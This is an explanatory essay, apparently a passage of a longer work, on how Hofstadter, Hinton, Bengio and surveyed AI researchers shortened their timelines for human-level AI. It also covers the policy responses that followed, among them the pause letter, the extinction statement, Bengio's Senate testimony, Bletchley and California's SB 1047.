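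The true story was already in print in the preface to the book's twentieth-anniversary edition, so this is a fair example of a model inventing a plausible past for a real person. It is weak evidence of how far GPT-4 was from human ability, since a ghostwriter who hadn't read the preface might have made the same guess. Hofstadter mainly worried that people would trust such writing. If enough of them treated systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities, he wrote, it would "undermine the very nature of truth". That could happen even if AI never became as capable as a person.

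### Whether he had changed his mind

The essays and the interview differ so much in tone that some readers wondered which reflected Hofstadter's real view. He had been privately terrified since at least 2014, so others asked whether he had changed his mind at all. But in 2014 he was still very sceptical that machines would overtake people soon, and in 2023 he expected it. He had also stopped denying, at least to Kim and Brooks, that there was any thought behind a chatbot's words.

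Hofstadter told Kim that chatbots were unreliable now and that they would surpass people soon, and these views are compatible. His statements that summer about whether chatbots understand are harder to reconcile. He told Kim that much of what they produced was "totally coherent" and that he felt obliged to see ideas in it. Shortly afterward, in the July essay, as quoted by The Decoder, he described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed".

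He may have been undecided. He was also writing for different purposes, and an essay urging people to do their own thinking would have been less persuasive if it had conceded that machines could think. The interview has its own bias. Hofstadter said that he thought about AI practically every day and that it had depressed him more than anything had for a very long time, and people in that state often expect the worst. His statements are good evidence that he no longer expected a wait of centuries, but they give little indication of what he expected instead.

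### The 2025 letter

Hofstadter seems to have said little in public about the pace of AI since 2023. The main exception is a letter to a reader who believed that a chatbot had shown signs of consciousness. Marcus published the letter as *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* in July 2025. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails in the previous year or two. Most quoted chatbots on "recursion", or self-reference, an idea readers knew from his books. One of the chatbots' equations was "Alignment x Love = Awakening".

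He told the reader that nothing in these passages resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking". The models had absorbed thousands of science-fiction stories about conscious robots and were good at sounding like them. He blamed the "Eliza effect", named after a primitive 1960s chatbot. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* explains that some of its users thought they were talking to an intelligent agent. He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death.

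This view is more skeptical than the one he gave Kim, when he said that GPT-4 seemed to have something that merited the word "I". But he was judging a particular kind of text for signs of a self. A machine could surpass people at most intellectual work without having a self, and in the letter he does not withdraw his fear that this will happen soon. He also sent the reader a piece based on his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot* to show the kind of conversation that would convince him a machine was thinking. He pointed out that all the models had already been trained on it, so a model that talked that way now might only be copying him.

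## Whether other AI researchers moved too, 2022 to 2026

Two large surveys recorded when thousands of other AI researchers expected human-level AI. The first ended about four months before the release of ChatGPT, and the second took place seven months after GPT-4. Between the two, the researchers' expected wait fell on average by about a third, while Hinton and Bengio cut theirs by more than two-thirds.

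### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran both surveys. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between June and August, 738 of them (17%) replied. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it expanded to six conferences and journals and offered $50 for taking part. That October, it got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses (15%).

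The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were also asked to consider what would be feasible, not what would be adopted, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

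Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they combined the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to arrival by year t, and n people answered, the combined forecast is

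F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Three people who put the chance by 2047 at 10%, 50% and 90% would produce a headline date of 2047, although it would be the median of only one of them.

The table gives the headline dates from these two surveys and from an earlier one in 2016. It includes a second question, about jobs.

| Even odds that machines can do | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
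|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their combined median had moved later, from 2062 to 2076 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The 13-year drop between the summer of 2022 and October 2023 broke sharply with this pattern, and a statistical test by Grace and colleagues suggests that it was very unlikely to be chance.

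Forecasts for particular skills moved much less. Both surveys included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, and the expected date came forward by one year on average. It became earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Most of these tasks were already expected within about ten years, so there was less room for a big change. Even so, researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for the distant goal more than for the steps towards it. They now expected 15 of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey to be achieved later than researchers had predicted in 2016.

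With a response rate of 15%, respondents could differ from those who didn't reply. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none that would change the results much. The wider choice of conferences doesn't explain the drop either, since authors from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who expect AI to succeed may be more likely to go into AI research, a bias that no response rate would fix. Senior people were also less likely to reply. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, according to AI Impacts. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so most of the forecasts were probably quick guesses.

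### Why tasks and jobs got such different dates

Because a job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every job. The second date in the table should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 75 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

AI Impacts randomly chose who got which question, so the 1,714 people who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations should have held similar views. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they offer some possibilities. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date than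 thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, though this should matter much only to those who thought a serious disruption was likely. Some people may also have considered the laws and customs that protect jobs, despite the instruction to consider only what was feasible.

The form of the answer also made a large difference. For HLMI, people asked for a number of years gave even odds at 17 years, while people asked for probabilities gave even odds at 34. The raw answers about occupations, set out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), were even harder to reconcile. The typical respondent gave even odds at 70 years when asked for a number of years, but a 10% chance within 50 years when asked for a probability. The average number of years for even odds was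 about 784,000, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

The answers are inconsistent in other ways too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a median 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. But Adamczewski's figures give a median 10% chance of AI doing every task within ten years. Every task includes an AI researcher's tasks, so the first number should be at least as large as the second.

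Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median of people's curves instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He was very unsure that the median was the better choice. Still, a reasonable analyst can get 2047 or 2073 from the same survey. The researchers themselves disagreed even more, with a quarter putting the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

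The survey gives some reason to trust the earlier date more. Respondents also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they joined it. If translation had covered a third of the distance in a researcher's ten years in the field, it would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median from this method was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for every task and far from the 93 they gave for every occupation. But the method covers only areas researchers were already working on, which may be easier than the rest.

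So the 2047 estimate is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. The change since 2022 deserves more weight. AI Impacts used almost the same wording and methods both times, so anything that distorted the answers in one year probably distorted them similarly in the other. The 48-year drop in the estimate for occupations should be interpreted more cautiously than the 13-year drop for tasks, because part of it reversed a 28-year rise between 2016 and 2022.

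### The field compared with the pioneers

The two drops differ greatly in years but are almost the same in proportion. The expected wait for every task fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the expected wait for every occupation fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. However respondents understood the questions, they seem to have shortened their timelines by about a third.

Hinton shortened his estimate from 30–50 years to 5–20. The midpoint fell 69%, from 40 years to 12.5. Bengio's expected wait fell 78%, from about 45 years to 10, on the lognormal reconstruction of his ranges. Both men therefore revised about twice as much as the field did.

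Hinton and Bengio were unusual in how far their views had moved. Their old views had been fairly ordinary. In 2022 the field expected a 38-year wait, which falls inside the range that Hinton remembered, and Bengio's was only slightly longer. Their new views were on the early side but not extreme. In Adamczewski's figures, at least 15% of the researchers who answered the HLMI question in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% or better chance of arriving within ten years, whichever form of the question they got.

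Their dates differ from the field's partly because the definitions differ. HLMI has to do every task, including wiring a house, more cheaply than a person. Bengio's human-level AI only has to match people on most cognitive tasks, so even someone who agreed with him would give a later date for HLMI. Comparing the proportion by which each timeline shortened reduces this problem, because each definition stayed roughly the same.

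The pioneers are also hard to compare with the survey because they are individuals and the survey figures are averages. Among thousands of researchers, some must have moved much further than a third and others not at all. Hinton and Bengio became examples of revised timelines because they changed their minds so much, so the average researcher probably moved less. They also recalled their old estimates later, while the surveyed researchers gave their earlier forecasts at the time.

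### Individual forecasters, and LeCun's dissent

A survey that draws a new sample each time can't show which people changed their minds, because that requires forecasts from the same person before and after the new models. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares successive forecasts by 13 named people, including Bengio, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But the comparison begins around 2023, when ChatGPT was already out, and many of the people in it are better known for forecasting than for AI research.

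One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had published an earlier revision of her timeline. In 2020, as an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, she estimated even odds of "transformative" AI by 2050, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022, some months before ChatGPT, she moved the date to 2040, which shortened the wait from 30 years to 18, or by 40%. She is a looser comparison for Hinton and Bengio because she is not a senior scientist with a long career in building AI. But her case shows that someone following the trends closely could shorten a timeline without being surprised by a chatbot.

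Amateur forecasters moved further than researchers. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Grace and colleagues give the 2023 median as 2039, so the expected wait had already halved by then. This revision was smaller than Hinton's or Bengio's.

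LeCun was much less impressed by the same models. He had long argued that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, as babies do largely by watching it, and he thought a system that learned mainly from text would miss most of this. He made the same point by comparing teenage drivers with self-driving cars. According to Bengio, LeCun had nonetheless shortened his estimate too, so they may have disagreed mostly about how much was still missing. LeCun's objection is stronger against early dates for HLMI, which includes physical work, than against Bengio's forecast, which concerned only cognitive tasks.

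### Newer surveys and how the forecasts have held up

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent data than the 2023 figures. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026.

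LEAP defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as a human worker. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system existed. If that did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

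These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held all the experts' median views would give that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI would be 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%). It would reach 50% sometime in the late 2050s.

That is about ten years later than the 2047 date in the AI Impacts survey, even though LEAP excludes physical work. The difference doesn't show that researchers have lengthened their timelines since 2023, because LEAP's experts include many people who are not AI researchers, and its question adds the time needed for most of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived. Its definition also refers to occupations, and the AI Impacts surveys got much later dates when they asked about occupations than when they asked about tasks.

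LEAP has the advantage of surveying the same people more than once. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across both groups, 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much. The ratings measure AI's expected impact, so they are only indirect evidence of when AGI might arrive.

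On questions with a clear answer, the forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the median forecast of LEAP's experts was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

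Researchers were much further off about mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025, but they disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, roughly 28 years before the surveyed researchers' median date. Researchers may be just as wrong about HLMI, but its date could depend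 on physical jobs such as wiring a house, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about those.

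## Public debate and first policy responses, 2023 and 2024

Hinton and Bengio presented their forecasts in newspapers, to legislatures and at an international summit, while the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave theirs anonymously. Between March 2023 and September 2024, one or both of them backed most of the prominent warnings about advanced AI, as well as a California bill that went to the governor. Hofstadter voiced his fears in interviews and essays but played no comparable part in policy.

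### The pause letter and Hinton's resignation

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, and liability for harm that AI causes.

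Kahn (2023) reported that the open letter had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the number later passed 31,000. Bengio was one of the first to sign, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Hinton did not sign. In *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, Metz (2023) explains that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left his job. Hinton also thought a pause was unrealistic. None of the leading laboratories agreed to one.

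A person could sign the letter without having a short timeline. It describes AI as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" but gives no date for human-level AI, and the six-month pause was only meant to allow time to write some rules.

Metz's article was the 1 May interview in which Hinton announced his resignation. A day later, the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) called sounding the alarm about AI "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era" that had attracted people as different as Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, but noted that insiders were getting particular attention.

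Much of the coverage dealt with regret and misuse rather than dates. Fortune (2023), for example, highlighted Hinton's remark that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. Reporters who wrote about timing sometimes went further than Hinton had. Hamilton (2023) headed part of an explainer, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, "AI may already be smarter than us", although Hinton told the BBC that same week that he did not think it was.

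His policy proposals at this stage lacked detail. According to Hamilton, he suggested an agreement on AI weapons modelled on the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention. Hamilton pointed out that the convention had probably not prevented the use of chlorine and sarin in the Syrian civil war.

### The extinction statement

Hinton did sign the next major document, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name comes first in the list of signatories and Bengio's second.

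Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed as well. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta did. IT Brew (2023) noted the absence of LeCun, who led AI research at Meta.

The organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. It contains no dates, probabilities or policies. A researcher who expected human-level AI in 2070 could sign it as readily as one who expected it in 2030, which helps explain why its signatories were so varied. But it also gave politicians who agreed with it no guidance on what to do or how soon.

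The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* opened with the executives and named three of them before mentioning Hinton and Bengio. For many readers, the news was probably that companies were warning about their own products.

### Bengio before the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified to a US Senate subcommittee with Amodei and Stuart Russell. In his written testimony, he put human-level AI "a few years to a couple of decades" away. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said "a few years or decades" when he spoke, which has no upper limit. Both times, he used the early end of the range to argue for "urgent efforts", preferably within months.

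He told the senators that they could reduce the danger by limiting who has access to powerful systems, requiring evidence that a system will do what its makers intend, monitoring how capable the systems become, and restricting what they can do in the world, for instance over the internet. He asked for licences, independent audits and a ban on systems that pose unacceptable risks. He wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. Because some people would break any rules, he also proposed that secure laboratories supervised by several countries develop defences against rogue AI.

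When the senators questioned him, he urged the government to stop companies from publishing the weights of large models. Training such a model might cost $100 million, he said, but once the weights were public, anyone could cheaply adapt it into, say, an internet troll. He also suggested that social media companies accept only users who had proved their identity, ideally in person.

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said all three witnesses had described a time horizon that people would have thought "unimaginable just a few years ago", and he backed a new regulatory agency. In his opening remarks he had mentioned a timeline of two years, which referred to Amodei's warning that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, a capability people could misuse long before any system reached human level. Blumenthal cited both timelines as reasons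 for urgency without distinguishing them.

In September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law centred on a licensing agency. Congress did not pass such a law. In December, Bengio submitted a further statement, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), for a Senate forum whose official title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* had described the July hearing as a sign of how quickly such fears had moved from science fiction into the mainstream.

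### Bletchley and rules that wait for a trigger

The UK government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. They agreed that the most capable models, which they called "frontier" AI, pose particular risks, and they also mentioned fairness, privacy and human rights.

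A week before the summit, Hinton, Bengio and other researchers had released a paper setting out what they wanted governments to do. *Science* published the final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The paper had 25 authors, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They wrote that current systems still lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long these would take to develop. But they thought people should take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans "across many critical domains" within "the current decade or the next", or by about 2040. They did not say how likely this was.

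They cited three growth rates to show how fast the field was moving. Each year, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates would give a leading training run about ten times the effective computing power of the previous year's (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). They thought technology companies had enough cash to make their latest runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. These are good reasons to expect rapid improvement for some years, but not to expect human-level AI by any particular date.

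The paper's main proposal was for governments to pass rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities. A law might provide, for example, that once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer must protect the weights from theft by foreign states. The duty would begin whenever models reached that point, and would cost the developer nothing if they never did. Because such rules would work on almost any timeline, people whose forecasts differ by 30 years could vote for the same law.

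Timing still matters because a regulator with expert staff has to exist before a model reaches the first trigger, and somebody has to notice when one does. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that a model lacks one. They therefore wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, as aircraft makers do, by presenting a structured argument that a system is safe. They also called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were on safety.

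### The international scientific report

Bengio joined the advisory board of the UK government's AI taskforce in September 2023. His most lasting role came out of the Bletchley summit, where the government announced that he would lead an international review of the science. He has written that it mattered to him that the government gave the scientists complete independence.

The interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) appeared in May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed, and 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them.

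Bengio's forecast does not appear in the summary, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the chair's views. According to the report, some experts think a slowdown in progress is by far the most likely outcome, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or even likely. It attributes much of this disagreement to differing views on whether scaling is enough or AI needs new breakthroughs, a question that had also divided the pioneers.

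They project that, if trends continued, by the end of 2026 some models would train with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest published in 2023 and use it 3 to 20 times as efficiently. Together, these gains would be equivalent to using 120 to 2,000 times as much computing power.

Attributing each view to "some experts" is fair to both camps, and governments that disagree about AI can all accept it. But it is less useful to anyone who must make a decision, because "some experts" could mean a tenth of the field or nine-tenths. Experts did hold a range of views, though, as the 2023 AI Impacts survey had shown.

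The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. For the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to risks from the most capable systems and added scenarios and forecasts from outside organisations to make the uncertainty more specific. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate, or "accelerate dramatically" if AI starts speeding up AI research. The senior advisers include Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many of the forecasts that alarm Hinton. An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the advisory panel in 2024, but the United States is not on the 2026 edition's list of countries.

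Bengio gives his own opinions elsewhere. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he says AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks, which leaves the matter "in the hands of the policymakers". He also co-chairs a separate UN panel with a wider remit, which issued a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

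### California's SB 1047

The pioneers' first big legislative fight was in California. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Biden had already used the 10²⁶ threshold in an executive order, and it was roughly five times the computation that outside researchers estimated for training GPT-4. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack that killed large numbers of people or did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

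In August, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders, calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. In support of the bill, Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, including him, had predicted how far AI would get.

Other eminent researchers opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created the image collection on which Hinton's students won their 2012 contest, argued in *Fortune* that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. She thought this would discourage them from openly sharing the models that universities and small companies depend on. Bengio replied in the same magazine. LeCun and Andrew Ng, another leading figure in deep learning, also opposed the bill, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement 15 months earlier,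 argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. It would therefore impose requirements on large models used for harmless work but not on small ones used for risky decisions, he argued.

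The bill's supporters reasonably replied that new abilities tend to appear in the largest models first. But Newsom's criticism has grown somewhat stronger since then, because many recent improvements have come from letting models use more computing power while they answer, which a training threshold does not cover.

### How much the pioneers changed

Governments paid far more attention to advanced AI at the end of 2023 than at the beginning. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Hinton and Bengio, because there were several other causes. ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history before either man mentioned a shorter timeline. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the UK government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce a week before Hinton's resignation became public. The Future of Life Institute had been campaigning for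 years, and the heads of the largest AI companies were also issuing warnings. These causes cannot be separated by counting news stories, because nearly every story about Hinton in May 2023 was also about ChatGPT.

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that by the autumn of 2023, the question of whether AI could threaten humanity's existence had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the Parliament in September. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, quoted it in a speech the week before the Bletchley summit. Both attributed it to experts as a group. Sunak added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk right now, so he was probably not acting on a short timeline.

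The evidence is more direct in the United States. At the July hearing, Blumenthal introduced Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI" and said the testimony had reinforced the public's fears. Wiener regularly cited Hinton and Bengio's support for SB 1047, but they endorsed the bill after he had written it with advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

The senators also had reasons unrelated to the pioneers. Blumenthal, Hawley and Amy Klobuchar all said that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. Hawley was mainly concerned about the power of large technology companies and would probably have wanted to restrain them regardless of AI timelines.

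Hinton and Bengio most likely contributed credibility. Without them, people could more easily have dismissed the extinction statement as marketing by companies that wanted to make their products sound powerful. Hinton had given up a job at one of those companies, and Bengio was a university professor. Their change of mind also made them newsworthy. Russell had been giving similar warnings for years and had never attracted as much attention.

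Cases in which their timelines made a difference are harder to find. The two most widely circulated documents, the pause letter and the extinction statement, contain no forecast. Officials repeated the warning that AI might be catastrophic far more often than they repeated an estimate of when. Blumenthal is the clearest exception, and he mixed Bengio's timeline with Amodei's. Hinton and Bengio both campaigned for a specific law against organised opposition only once, for SB 1047, which was vetoed.

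### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics thought the pioneers' influence was harmful because talk of extinction drew attention away from damage that AI was already doing. Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known 2021 paper about the risks of language models objected to it. The letter cited their paper as evidence of danger, but they had written about harms such as bias and the spread of false information. They thought the signatories had neglected these to focus on imaginary future minds.

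In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. Critics also say that talk of doomsday benefits AI companies because it makes their products sound formidable and encourages governments to regulate systems that do not exist yet instead of the ones on sale.

Bengio and colleagues reply that present and future harms often have similar causes and remedies. An independent audit, for example, can check a model for both racial bias and hacking ability. Some measures do address both kinds of harm, but SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with catastrophes, and the time legislators spend on one bill leaves them less for others.

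There is little sign that legislators were distracted from present problems. At the July hearing, after three witnesses had testified about dangers including loss of control, Blumenthal's first question was about false information in the 2024 election. Hawley first asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. In the month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed 17 other AI bills, many of them about present problems such as faked images.

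The effect on the public is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

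Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment concern about AI's capacity to cause them rose by 0.18 points. All the groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

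One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and even if none of the effects were real, three or four results would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, this result fell just short of the threshold, and it did not reappear in the third experiment.

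The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They don't fully test the critics' claim, which is about limited attention. A participant can rate two dangers as equally serious, but an editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. The participants also answered soon after reading, and months of such coverage might have a different effect.

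### Whether shorter timelines change what people want

Another experiment varied the timeline people were shown. In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who had also led the 2019 resurvey of AI researchers, surveyed 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups each read a different date, 2026, 2030 or 2060, for when experts expected AI that could replace workers in a wide range of jobs. A control group received no date. The 30-year gap between the two later dates is about as large as the change in Hinton's own forecast.

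According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group but wanted the same policies.

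With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a very small effect but probably not a large one. Oddly, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable than an imminent upheaval.

If that is the explanation, it could matter who makes the forecast. The participants read about unnamed experts, and a forecast from a famous scientist who admits to having been wrong might persuade more of them. The experiment was about jobs, so it is weaker evidence about policies to prevent catastrophe. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that try to engage the public on AI, conclude that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation either. They found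 that people become more concerned when they hear about lost work, damaged relationships and mental health.

The public may have needed little persuading about regulation in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which people in seven countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, chose between packages of AI policies. They generally preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones.

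## Further shortening in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Hinton and Bengio both thought that language models still lacked reliable reasoning. Developers had made the models' reasoning much more reliable by early 2025, and by September 2026 Hinton and Bengio had co-authored a paper on what might happen once AI systems do most AI research. Hinton's forecasts changed less than headlines suggested, and someone else made the most alarming forecast linked to him that autumn.

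### Hinton's range of April 2025

In April 2025, Hinton told CBS that superintelligence might be 4 to 19 years away and that there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". PPC Land, a marketing news site, presented this as a significantly shorter timeline than the one in his March 2023 CBS interview.

Strictly speaking, Hinton's April 2025 forecast was a year later than the one he gave the Guardian in May 2023. His earlier range of 5 to 20 years meant 2028 to 2043, while 4 to 19 years from April 2025 means 2029 to 2044. He probably took his familiar range and subtracted one year, although two had passed.

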